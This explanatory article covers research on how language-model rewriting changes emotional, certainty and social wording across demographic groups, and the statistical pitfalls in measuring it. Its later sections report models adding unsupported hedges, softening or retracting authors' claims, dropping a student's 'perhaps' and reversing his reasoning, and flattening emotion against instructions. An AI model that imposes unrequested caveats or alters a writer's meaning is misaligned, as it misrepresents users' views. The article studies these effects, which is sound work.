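# How Language-Model Rewriting Changes Emotional, Cognitive and Social Wording Across Demographic Groups, and the Fairness Risks

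## Language-model rewriting, word categories and group differences in writing

In language-model rewriting, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, revises text that a person has already written. This differs from asking a model to write an email from a one-line instruction, where the person supplies almost none of the wording. Researchers can compare a rewritten text with the original and count what changed.

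The changes matter because readers judge writers by their wording, and because groups (women and men, older and younger writers, speakers of different dialects) word things a little differently on average. Rewriting may change everyone's words, it may change one group's words more than another's, and someone may fare worse as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because rewriting could change all groups' words equally, or change one group's words more without harming anyone.

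Take an invented complaint from a tenant, with the words to watch in bold:

> Hi Dana, the heating broke on Monday and I am **angry** that **you never** called **us** back. I am **really** worried about my mother. **Maybe** the boiler is just old. Can **you please help**?

A polished version, also invented, might read:

> Dear Dana, I am writing to report that the heating failed on Monday, and I was **disappointed** not to receive a response. I am also worried about the effect of the cold on my mother. The boiler has **probably** reached the end of its life. I would **appreciate your** prompt attention to this matter.

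The rewrite changes the emotion word "angry" to "disappointed" but keeps "worried". It also changes the certainty words, removing "never" and "really" and replacing "maybe" with "probably", so the tenant's guess about the boiler now sounds more certain. Social words decreased the most, with "appreciate" and "your" replacing "you", "us", "please" and "help". Dana would learn much the same facts from either email but might form a different impression of the tenant.

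### What people ask for, and how often

People ask language models to correct punctuation, to change clarity, length or tone, or to rewrite the whole text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave 55 people access to a model while they wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Twelve refused to let it write any of the essay. Others used it to suggest ideas, expand or finish what they had begun, comment on their writing, or write the entire essay. The researchers based five kinds of revision request for their later experiments on these uses: general improvement, minimal edits, grammar only, completion and expansion. Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Keepers*, used two requests that they chose to be neutral. One asked the model for the best syntax and grammar plus any other necessary revisions, and the other asked it to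 rephrase the text.

A model asked to correct grammar can also change a writer's meaning or how certain the writer sounds. In one student essay that Abdulhai and colleagues gave to models, the student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, dropped the "perhaps". It also changed the claim that the perks do not outweigh the cons into a claim that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reasoning. The prompt included an expert's comments on the draft, which may account for some of the change. Sourati and colleagues give a milder example, in which a student wrote "I guess" about the effect of ten days' rain on people's moods and a model asked to correct the grammar changed it to "I believe".

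People commonly use language models to revise their writing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing accounted for 40 percent of work-related messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, work-related or not, users asked the model to modify text they supplied. That share includes translation and critique, so the share for rewriting alone is smaller. An automated classifier categorized the messages. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still listed writing among the leading uses of the service, which had more than a billion users.

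### How LIWC counts words

Much of the research measures wording with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program developed by the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues. The current version, LIWC-22, has over 100 built-in dictionaries, each a list of words, word stems and emoticons that its makers associate with a psychological category. For each dictionary, the program calculates the category share, which is the percentage of words in a text that match the list. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0 percent for positive emotion.

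The tenant's second sentence, "I am really worried about my mother," has seven words. "Really" is on the certitude list, "worried" on the anxiety list and "mother" on the social list, so each of those categories scores 1/7, or 14.3 percent. Anxiety is part of negative emotion, which is part of affect, so "worried" also adds 14.3 percent to those two broader categories.

The rewritten sentence, "I am also worried about the effect of the cold on my mother," has 13 words. The certitude share drops to zero, and "effect" adds 7.7 percent to the cause category. The anxiety share falls from 14.3 to 7.7 percent, even though "worried" is still there, because the sentence is longer. A model that lengthens a text by adding words lowers the share of every kind of word it does not add, so a fall in emotion share can mean that the model removed emotion words, added other words, or both.

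These are the categories that matter most for rewriting, with a few typical entries:

| Category | What it collects | Sample words |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | all emotional and evaluative words | good, love, bad, hate |
| Positive emotion | pleasant feelings | happy, love, hope |
| Negative emotion | unpleasant feelings | hate, hurt, tired |
| Anxiety | worry and fear | worry, afraid, nervous |
| Insight | thinking and understanding | know, think, feel |
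| Cause | reasons and effects | because, why, effect |
| Certitude | confidence and emphasis | really, actually, of course |
| Tentative | hedging | maybe, perhaps, guess |
| Social | people and dealings with them | you, we, she, mother |
| Politeness | courtesies | please, thanks |
| Prosocial | helping and caring | help, care, thank |
| Conflict | fighting and hostility | fight, attack, kill |

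Two features of LIWC's categories complicate comparisons between studies. LIWC-22 separates emotion from "tone", a broader pair of lists covering good and bad words generally, so a text can become more positive in tone without naming more feelings. Older versions also had a single certainty category that included "always" and "never", which LIWC-22 moved to a separate all-or-none list. The tenant's "never" would therefore count towards certainty in an older study but not towards LIWC-22's certitude category in a newer one.

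### Where the counts go wrong

LIWC's developers call it "a relatively crude instrument". It counts "This is not good" as positive, and *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025), a literature review, uses this example to show the weakness of word lists in general. LIWC also counts the ironic "Great, another delay" as positive, and it counts "mad" as an anger word even when being "mad about" someone means being fond of them.

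LIWC's makers respond that someone who is happy will usually use several happy words and few angry ones, so an occasional misread word has little effect on the total. This argument is reasonable for long texts but weakens as texts get shorter, and LIWC's guidance advises some skepticism below 25 to 50 words. The tenant's draft has 34 words, so adding or removing a single match moves a category by almost three percentage points. Studies of emails and short posts therefore need many texts to produce meaningful averages.

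Rewriting further weakens that defence, because a model may change the wordings that LIWC misreads. If it turns "This is not good" into "This is bad", LIWC records a shift from positive to negative emotion, although the meaning has hardly changed. Comparing the texts before and after rewriting cancels out only the errors that are the same in both.

The name of a word category does not always describe how its words are used. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men* (Park, Yaden and colleagues, 2016) cites a finding that people who had felt a self-transcendent unity used more "cognitive process" words. The most common of these were "all", "ever" and "every", which probably referred to a greater whole and had little to do with reasoning.

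LIWC's word lists may also fit some writers better than others. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) examined Twitter vocabulary with a statistical model that linked words to African American or white users. A standard dictionary of 627,685 entries lacked 58.2 percent of the words at least twice as likely in the white-aligned text, and 79.1 percent of those at least twice as likely in the African American-aligned text. The same problem could affect LIWC, although the paper did not test it and LIWC's own lists include some informal forms. A word that LIWC does not recognise counts toward the total word count but not toward any category. If a language model respells an unrecognised emotion word in standard English, the emotion share can rise even though the emotion has not changed. The software-engineering review notes that second-language writers often use a narrower vocabulary,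 which could also shift their scores for reasons unrelated to psychology.

### How groups differed before language models

Gender is the most studied of these group differences. In *Gender Differences in Language Use*, Newman and colleagues (2008) used LIWC to analyze more than 14,000 text files from 70 studies. Women used more words about psychological and social processes, including emotion words, personal pronouns and references to family. Men referred more to objects and impersonal topics, and swore more. The differences were larger on tasks that constrained the writer less, so a diary should show a larger gap than a cover letter.

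Most of the differences that Newman and colleagues reported were small, however, with a Cohen's d of 0.20 or less. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a d of 0.20 means that the two groups' curves overlap by about 92 percent. A randomly chosen woman would then outscore a randomly chosen man about 56 percent of the time on a word category that women use more, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

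Park and colleagues found much the same with a different method. They used an algorithm to sort the vocabulary of 52,401 Facebook users, who had stated their own gender, into 1,281 topics of words that tend to occur together. The average absolute gender difference was d = 0.12, and only five topics reached 0.5. The largest difference, at 0.63, was for a topic that included "excited", "tomorrow" and "soooo". The users were mostly young (the median age across the wider sample was 23) and were chatting to friends with very few constraints on how they wrote, which makes the small average more striking.

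Yet Park and colleagues also note that statistical models can identify a writer's gender with accuracies above 90 percent. They can do this because small differences add up across many cues. If a hundred independent cues each had a d of 0.12, their combined d would be 0.12 times the square root of 100, or 1.2. Around 450 such cues would be enough for 90 percent accuracy. Real words are far from independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it explains how a program can identify gender well from differences that no reader would notice individually.

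In earlier experiments that Park and colleagues review, judges who did not know the writers' gender tended to rate women's language as nicer and more intellectual, and men's as stronger and more aggressive. So a rewrite that changes a few warm or forceful words could plausibly affect readers' impressions, even where the original gap between the groups was slight.

Word use also varies with personality. Sourati and colleagues describe a 1999 study of 1,203 psychology students in which those who scored higher on neuroticism used more negative-emotion words. As with gender, this is a tendency across many people and a poor basis for judging an individual.

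### Where group labels come from

Before anyone can compare groups, each text needs a group label, and there are three main ways of getting one.

The most direct source of group labels is the writer's own report or a reliable outside record. Sourati and colleagues used questionnaire scores for personality and biographical records for 710 members of the US Congress, and gave the model none of this information. Researchers can use such labels to test whether rewriting affects the texts of real women and real men differently, but not to explain why, because groups write about different things in different settings and a model may respond to the topic alone. The congressional records run from the 1870s to the 2010s, and few women sat in Congress for most of that time, so differences between male and female speakers may partly reflect the eras in which they spoke.

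When writers have not been asked their gender, researchers often guess it from their names. Pervez and Titus (2024), in *Inclusivity in Large Language Models*, used a software library to assign genders to the author names on 3,390 scientific abstracts. They kept only the papers whose authors were all classified as the same gender, 946 male and 418 female, which excluded about 60 percent of the collection. OpenAI collects users' self-reported age but not their gender, so the gender charts in its *Signals individual data* are based on first names. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) excludes names that are not typically masculine or feminine, and omits a country when at least half its active users have names the method cannot classify.

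Wrong guesses tend to make differences between groups look smaller. If a tenth of the people under each label belong under the other, and they write like their true group, a comparison will show only 80 percent of the real gap. The exclusions are harder to correct for because they affect some languages and naming traditions more than others. Name-based labels work well enough for broad averages over large collections, but they are weak evidence about anyone whose name or gender the software does not handle.

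The third method, an identity-swap test, states the writer's group in the prompt. A researcher gives a model the same text several times, sometimes saying that a woman wrote it and sometimes that a man did, and compares the rewrites. Because only the label changes, it must cause any consistent difference beyond the model's ordinary run-to-run variation. Self-reports and names can't establish this. But the text may have no real author from either group, so the test doesn't show how women or men actually write. A large effect would not apply to users who never mention who they are. Even if the test finds no effect, the model may still remove more of what is distinctive from one group's prose than from another's.

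## How to measure whether rewriting changes one group's words more than another's

Suppose a researcher has several hundred emails, each with a group label, asks a model to polish them all and runs LIWC on both versions. For any one word category, the average shift is the change in a group's mean category share:

> average shift = mean share after − mean share before

The group gap is the difference between two groups' mean shares, taken either before or after rewriting:

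> group gap = women's mean share − men's mean share

The difference in shifts compares how far the two groups moved. It always equals the change in the gap, because both calculations use the same four means:

> difference in shifts = women's average shift − men's average shift = gap after − gap before

In an invented example, emotion words make up 5.0 percent of women's emails and 4.0 percent of men's, a gap of 1.0 percentage point. Here are three possible results of rewriting:

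| Result | Women's share | Men's share | Women's shift | Men's shift | Gap after | Difference in shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shifts | 5.0 → 3.5 | 4.0 → 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Compression | 5.0 → 3.5 | 4.0 → 3.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Widened gap | 5.0 → 4.5 | 4.0 → 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 |

With equal shifts, both groups lose about a third of their emotion share and the gap stays the same. Subtracting one group's shift from the other's cancels the change they share, so a large change for everyone can leave no difference in shifts. Women's emails change by the same amount under equal shifts and under compression, so measuring that group alone can't distinguish the two cases. When the gap widens, the men's emails change most.

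### A simple model of compression

A simple equation separates two reasons why groups might move by different amounts:

> after = a + b × before + c × group

Here "before" and "after" are the category's share of a text before and after rewriting, and "group" is 1 for a woman's text and 0 for a man's. The constant a applies to everyone. The slope b is the fraction of a difference between two originals that remains in their rewrites. The coefficient c is how much higher the share is in a woman's rewrite than in a man's when their originals had the same share.

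Averaged over each group, the equation gives a + b × (women's mean before) + c for women and a + b × (men's mean before) for men. Subtracting the second from the first removes a:

> gap after = b × gap before + c

Subtracting the original gap from both sides gives the difference in shifts:

> difference in shifts = (b − 1) × gap before + c

If b is below 1, rewriting compresses the texts towards a common style. The compression row of the table fits a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0. With those values, a text with 2.0 percent emotion words does not change, and every other text moves halfway towards 2.0. Women's emails start 3.0 points above that level and lose 1.5, while men's start 2.0 points above it and lose 1.0. The same rule applies to both groups, but women's emails change more because they start further from the common style. If the common style had 6.0 percent emotion words, more than either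 group uses, men's emails would change more.

The widened gap fits a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 1.5. Compression alone would have halved the gap to 0.5, but the group term, c, adds 1.5.

Real differences in shifts are likely to be much smaller than these. If two groups start 0.2 standard deviations apart, which is at the upper end of most gender differences in word use, and rewriting halves the gap, their shifts differ by only 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take roughly 600 texts from each group, assuming that original and rewritten shares correlate at 0.8. Finding no difference between groups in a study of 100 texts is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. The straight-line equation is also only approximate, because a share cannot fall below zero, so a group that starts with very few anxiety words can lose only those few.

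A slope below 1 doesn't prove compression by itself, because rewriting could pull extreme texts towards the middle while scattering others outwards, leaving the overall spread as wide as before. It helps to compare the spread before and after rewriting as well. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) did this for writing complexity in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* and found statistically significant reductions in variance of 21 to 50 percent. Their complexity score combines vocabulary variety and sentence structure, so emotion or social words would need a separate test.

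### Lord's paradox

Two sets of values in the equation fit the equal-shifts row. One is a = −1.5, b = 1 and c = 0, which means every email loses 1.5 points. The other is a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.5. Both produce the same group means, so we can distinguish them only by the pattern of individual texts within each group.

Under the second set of values, a woman's and a man's emails that both started at 4.5 percent would end up at 3.25 and 2.75 percent. Two researchers could analyze the data without arithmetical error and reach different results. One who compares raw changes would report no difference between the groups, while one who adjusts for the starting share by comparing texts that began at the same level would report that women's rewrites come out 0.5 percentage points more emotional.

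The statistician Frederic Lord described this conflict in 1967, using the example of students' weight over a year of eating in university dining halls. *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* simulates it with 100 women and 100 men. The women's average falls from 56.20 to 55.75 kilograms and the men's from 70.90 to 70.08, and a test of the weight changes shows no significant difference between the sexes (p = 0.68). But in Lord's example, men weigh more in June than women who weighed the same in September. This happens because people's weights tend to drift towards the average for their sex, so a 63-kilogram woman will tend to lose weight and a 63-kilogram man will tend to gain it.

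*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* points out that Lord's two answers were "no effect" and "an effect", and reports no known published example in which the sign reverses. The equation does allow a reversal. With a starting gap of 1.0, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the difference in shifts is −0.25, so women lose more emotion words in the raw changes, but their rewrites keep more in the adjusted comparison.

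In *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome*, Van Breukelen (2026) compared the two methods on yes-or-no outcomes using invented datasets of 1,000 people per group. When the groups started at different levels and changed in parallel, adjustment showed a highly significant group effect and the analysis of change showed none. When the groups converged, the results were reversed. The methods also disagreed on real data from a Dutch smoking-prevention program for schoolchildren. Only the adjusted analysis showed a program effect after five months, and only the analysis of change showed one after nine months.

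The difference in shifts shows whether rewriting brings women's and men's emails closer together, while c shows whether a woman and a man who used equally many emotion words would get equally emotional rewrites. Adjusting for the original wording can't answer the first question, because it removes the differences between rewrites that come from women and men wording their originals differently.

*Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* objects to raw changes too, arguing that they don't give meaningful causal estimates when the groups weren't assigned at random. Raw changes therefore can't show that being a woman causes a larger change. The objection matters less for the claim that rewriting narrowed a gap. Lord's students might have gained or lost weight on any diet, but an email stays the same unless someone rewrites it, so the researcher knows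 what would have happened without the model.

### How noisy counts distort the model

Another weakness of adjustment is that it depends on an accurate starting score. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, hand-checked LIWC's coding of posts by eight users of a white nationalist forum. In the worst cases, only 49.6 percent of the words LIWC assigned to a category belonged there, and LIWC found only 41.7 percent of the words that did belong. LIWC may code emails more accurately than extremist slang, but it will still make some errors.

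Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting*, worked out how large a false effect such errors create. When nothing real has changed, adjustment produces a false effect of this size:

> false effect = true difference between groups × share of variance in starting scores that is noise

Variance here means variance within groups. Eriksson and Häggström tested the formula on 1,000 simulated datasets of schoolchildren whose ability never changed between two tests. Half the variance was noise and the true effect of the trait on ability was 0.4, so the formula predicts a false effect of 0.2. The average estimate across the simulations was 0.2004, and more than 98 percent of the estimates were above zero.

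Suppose a model lowers everyone's emotion share by exactly 1.5 points, and half of the variance in LIWC's counts is noise. The regression will return b = 0.5 and c = 0.5. These match the second set of values in the equal-shifts row, but here both the compression and the group effect are artifacts of the noise. The difference in shifts would still correctly be zero, because random errors average out of the group means.

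The bias from words LIWC misreads is smaller if the model leaves those words alone, because LIWC then makes the same errors in the original and the rewrite. Collecting more texts doesn't reduce the bias. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) found that false-positive rates were highest in large samples, in some cases approaching 100 percent, because larger samples make the estimate of the false effect more precise.

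It is hard to say how much of a typical LIWC score is noise. *The Grievance Dictionary* (2020) reports an average internal reliability of 0.34 for LIWC's 2015 categories, on a scale where 1 would mean that the words in a category rise and fall together. This figure understates LIWC's reliability, because someone who has just written "happy" is less likely to also write "glad".

Eriksson and Häggström recommend measuring people twice before any treatment and running the analysis on those two scores. Any effect it finds must be false, because no treatment has happened yet. For rewriting, a researcher could split each original email in half and treat one half as "before" and the other as "after". A group effect between the halves would be a warning that the analysis can produce false group effects. The test would overstate the problem, though, because a rewrite is more similar to its original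 than the two halves of an email are to each other.

All of this assumes that LIWC measures both groups' writing equally well. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) found that its dictionaries covered about 96 percent of the words in two collections of English interviews but only 72 to 83 percent in three Chinese collections. Coverage should differ less between groups writing in the same language, but if it is uneven, the measured gap, b and c will all be wrong.

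### Common statistical errors

A gap between groups can be significant before rewriting and not significant afterwards even if it barely changed, so this pattern doesn't show that rewriting removed the gap. In one result from Sourati and colleagues, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use went from 0.064 (p = 0.020) to 0.055 (p = 0.080). The p-value crossed the usual threshold of 0.05, but the correlation hardly changed. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* gives an example with even closer p-values, 0.009 and 0.011, which fall on either side of a threshold of 0.01.

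The remedy is to calculate each text's shift and compare the two groups' shifts directly in a single test, which statisticians call a test of the interaction. Biologists often leave this step out. In *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021) found 53 articles claiming that females and males had responded differently to a treatment or some other factor. Only 16 reported a significant interaction.

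A gap between groups after rewriting may have existed before it, so it is also a mistake to treat the gap alone as evidence that the model treated the groups differently. *Best practices to promote rigor and reproducibility* similarly explains that a difference between men's and women's rates of heart disease doesn't mean that aspirin works better for one of them. In the equal-shifts row, the gap is 1.0 both before and after rewriting.

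A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, so it measures how clearly the difference stands out from chance variation. Pervez and Titus misread it as a ratio between the groups, taking a t of −5.86 to mean that women used 5.86 times as many words as men. If women's abstracts averaged 210 words and men's 190, with a standard error of 3.4 for the difference, t would be about 5.9, but women's abstracts would be only 1.1 times as long. With four times as many abstracts, t would double to about 12 and the ratio would still be 1.1.

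Researchers also sometimes ignore the pairing between each rewrite and its original. An emotional email usually stays fairly emotional after rewriting, so a paired test can account for the differences between emails. For example, the emotion shares of 100 emails might have a standard deviation of 3 points in both versions and a correlation of 0.8 between versions. If the average shift is 0.6 points, a paired test gives t = 3.2, which is clearly significant, while an unpaired test gives t = 1.4, which isn't. Sourati and colleagues used unpaired tests for some of their word-category comparisons, so they may have missed some real shifts.

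Pooling originals and rewrites as if they came from separate people causes the opposite problem, because it makes the sample seem larger than it is. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives the example of ten participants measured twice. With ten data points, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant, but counting all 20 measurements lowers that threshold to 0.44. Likewise, rewriting one email with three models and several prompts doesn't produce a dozen independent emails.

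Testing many LIWC categories can also produce false positives. Someone who tests 35 categories at the 5 percent level should expect nearly two even if rewriting has no effect, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 83 percent. Pervez and Titus tested about that many and mention no correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 35 tests would lower it from 0.05 to 0.0014. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) applied this correction to all 117 LIWC variables. Because the Bonferroni correction is strict enough to hide small real effects, some researchers prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among significant results. *How to Use and Report on p-values* also suggests reporting estimates with confidence intervals, which show how large an effect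 might be.

Finally, percentage points are easy to confuse with percent. In the equal-shifts row, both groups lose 1.5 percentage points, but that is 30 percent of women's starting share and 37.5 percent of men's. If a model instead cut everyone's emotion share by 30 percent, women's would fall to 3.5 percent and men's to 2.8 percent, narrowing the gap to 0.7 percentage points. The change would be equal in percent but not in percentage points. Both scales are legitimate, but researchers should choose one before they see the results.

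### Applying a trait classifier to rewrites

Word categories cover only the cues someone thought to list. A trait classifier, which learns to predict a writer's gender, age or personality from text, can combine hundreds of weak cues that LIWC would miss. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on part of their original texts and tested them on the rest, repeating this 40 times with different random seeds. They kept only the classifiers that beat chance on the originals and applied them to the rewrites. If accuracy falls on the rewrites, rewriting has disturbed the patterns the classifier relied on.

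A classifier that identifies a writer's group from original texts can lose accuracy on rewrites even when the groups remain equally far apart. Suppose it labels any email with more than 4.5 percent emotion words as a woman's. If every woman's original has 5.0 percent and every man's has 4.0, the classifier is always right. If rewriting lowers both figures by 1.5 points, to 3.5 and 2.5, it labels every email as a man's and its accuracy drops to 50 percent, although the gap between the groups is still one point. A second classifier, trained on the rewrites, would separate the groups perfectly. Training one can test whether rewriting removed the group information or only changed the word rates that reveal it.

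Sourati and colleagues also measured how lopsided the predictions became:

> imbalance = |predictions of class 1 − predictions of class 0| / total predictions

In the example, the imbalance rises from 0 to 1. That would be a real finding about how such a classifier judges rewritten emails, but it would not show that the model had changed women's emails more than men's.

Classifiers can also miss changes in tone. A classifier that identifies women in Congress partly by the subjects they speak about may be just as accurate after rewriting, because a rewrite usually keeps the subject. Human readers may notice quite different features from the ones a classifier uses.

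### The identity-swap test

In an identity-swap test, both versions of the prompt contain the same text to rewrite, so the gap before rewriting is zero and the equation reduces to gap after = c. Lord's paradox cannot arise because there is no starting difference to adjust for, and any word miscounted in the original is miscounted equally for both labels.

However, in a swap test c measures only the effect of the stated identity, so the test misses any response to the writing itself. In a regression on real women's and men's texts, c includes the effect of anything that differs between the groups besides the starting share, such as topic, sentence length or other aspects of style.

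Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researcher needs several rewrites of each text under each label, and should check how much two batches with the same label differ. The researcher should also include prompts with no label. If stating any gender makes the rewrite warmer, comparing "woman" with "man" will not reveal that effect. Averages can also hide effects, since a label that softens complaints and hardens cover letters could have an average effect of zero.

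### What similarity scores miss

Researchers often check whether a rewrite has kept its meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and equals 1 when they point the same way. Sourati and colleagues found that 87 percent of their similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs by hand, with an average rating of 2.97 out of 3.

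These scores are good evidence that the rewrites kept to the subject, but weak evidence about tone. The human raters judged whether the two texts conveyed the same information. In one of the paper's examples, a frightened narrator strapped to a chair says "I could still rotate my torso". Asked for an academic style, GPT-3.5 wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". The rewrite conveys much the same information, but it loses the narrator's fear and reads like a medical report.

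The cosine similarity between a text's embeddings before and after rewriting can stay high even if the text goes from warm to equally cold. Suppose the original embedding has length 1 and one of its many dimensions represents warmth, with a value of 0.15. If rewriting changes that value to −0.15 and leaves the other dimensions alone, the cosine similarity is 1 − 2 × 0.15², or 0.955. Real embeddings rarely represent warmth in a single dimension, but the same arithmetic applies to any direction that accounts for a small part of the embedding.

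Similarity scores also don't show the direction of a change. If rewriting made women's emails colder and men's warmer by the same amount, both groups could have identical scores.

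## What rewriting does to emotion, certainty and social words on average

Rewriting makes personal writing less personal. In tests from 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all removed first-person pronouns and contractions and chose longer, more varied words. The average effect on emotion and certainty is less clear because studies have found shifts in opposite directions, depending on the text, the request and the counting method.

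### Emotion

In a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2025, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had language models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*. The researchers found the same with Amazon reviews, with different models, and even when prompts told the model to keep the original sentiment. When they repeated earlier studies of public feeling about climate change on the rephrased tweets, they got notably different results.

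An earlier version of the paper, described in Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment*, used GPT-4 to rephrase tweets and a program called VADER to score their sentiment. VADER looks up how pleasant or unpleasant each word is, adjusts for negation, words like "very", capital letters and exclamation marks, and combines the results into one score between −1 and 1. "This heat is HORRIBLE!!!" therefore scores as more negative than "This heat is unpleasant", although each sentence has one emotion word. Some of the apparent fading may come from rewording tweets that VADER had wrongly scored as extreme.

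Abdulhai and colleagues found more emotion words after rewriting, both positive and negative. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the one the student actually made. The students typically changed the density of any kind of emotion word by less than 5 percent. The models raised positive words by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent. (The paper's introduction describes both as roughly doubling, which these figures don't support.)

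Rewriting also raised the share of emotion words in personal stories, though by less. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 first-person stories, and the density of emotion words rose by an average of 14.4 percent.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. VADER measures intensity and the balance of positive and negative, while the other two studies measured density, the share of words that appear on an emotion list. If a model changes "furious" to "concerned", the intensity drops but the density stays the same. If a passage goes from three positive and two negative words to five positive and four negative, the density nearly doubles, but positive words still outnumber negative ones by one.

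The choice of word list also affects the results. Abdulhai and colleagues and van Nuenen both used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links words to emotions by association, so "accident" counts towards fear although it names no feeling. Formal prose can contain a higher share of such words simply because it uses fewer function words (such as "the", "of" and "I"). In van Nuenen's rewrites, the share of function words fell by 8.4 percent. If they made up about half of the originals, the share of all other words rose by about 8 percent. That alone would raise emotion density by about 8 percent, more than half of the increase van Nuenen found.

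The texts also differed before rewriting. People often tweet angrily about the climate, while students' newspaper-style essays are usually more measured. If models pull both towards a moderately emotional common style, tweets would lose emotion and essays would gain it. The evidence for this is indirect. In van Nuenen's stories, the use of contractions fell sharply in transcripts of speech (d = −1.15), less in Reddit posts (−0.53) and hardly at all in written recollections (−0.11), which fits the idea that texts further from the common style change more.

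The requests also differed, with Yifei Wang's team asking for rephrasing and Abdulhai and colleagues asking for a better essay, which may invite persuasive language. The increase in emotion words was larger when the researchers left out the expert comments, so the comments don't explain it.

The most likely explanation is that rewriting tones down the strongest feelings while adding mildly emotional words. Scoring the tweets and the essays with both methods would test this.

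### Certainty and reasoning

Whether a rewrite sounds more or less certain depends heavily on what the user asks for. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, tested 12 models on 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They counted a qualification as unsupported if nothing in the paragraph justified it, and they tracked whether the rewrite softened or retracted each of the authors' claims. When they asked only for polishing, no model added unsupported qualifications. When they asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, recent GPT models hedged a great deal:

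| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words (results paragraphs) | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

One rewrite dropped a conclusion the authors had confirmed and substituted the statement that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

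Models can add unsupported qualifications even when the prompt doesn't mention a reviewer. When Liao and colleagues asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many as they did for peer review, and GPT-6-astra added about 80 percent as many. Asking the models to maximize the chance of acceptance had much less effect. A request to check the claims seems to trigger these qualifications, so a user who asks a model to "make sure this is right" may get a more tentative text than one who asks for a polish.

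Some of that caution is justified. Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's rewrites with the full papers and judged that most of its retractions corrected real overstatements, but that most of the added qualifications they checked were not useful to a careful reader.

These counts cover lost certainty, so they miss rewrites that make a writer sound more certain, as Claude Haiku did when it dropped a student's "perhaps". Such changes are easy to overlook. In a passage from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". A DeepSeek model judging the edits rejected this change when it was the only edit, but approved it as minor when it was part of a broader rewrite. Across the topics tested, putting the same change inside a broader rewrite raised wrongful approvals by 23 percentage points for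 GLM and 60 for DeepSeek, with Qwen and Gemma in between.

That experiment measured how well models check rewrites, so it doesn't show how often rewriting turns "often" into "always". It suggests that studies that use a model to judge whether a rewrite preserves meaning will undercount such changes. LIWC-22's certitude category would also miss the change from "often" to "always", because it excludes "always". Liao and colleagues used an automated coder for an easier task, detecting added qualifications, and it caught 97 percent of those the researchers planted.

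A model can also weaken a writer's whole position. Abdulhai and colleagues studied essays on money and happiness, comparing people who had access to gpt-4o-mini with 45 people who did not. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users, who had the model generate roughly 40 percent or more of their text, than in the group without access. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. However, they mostly had the model write for them, which is different from rewriting. The researchers assigned access at random but let people choose how much to use the model, so those with no strong opinion may have relied on it more.

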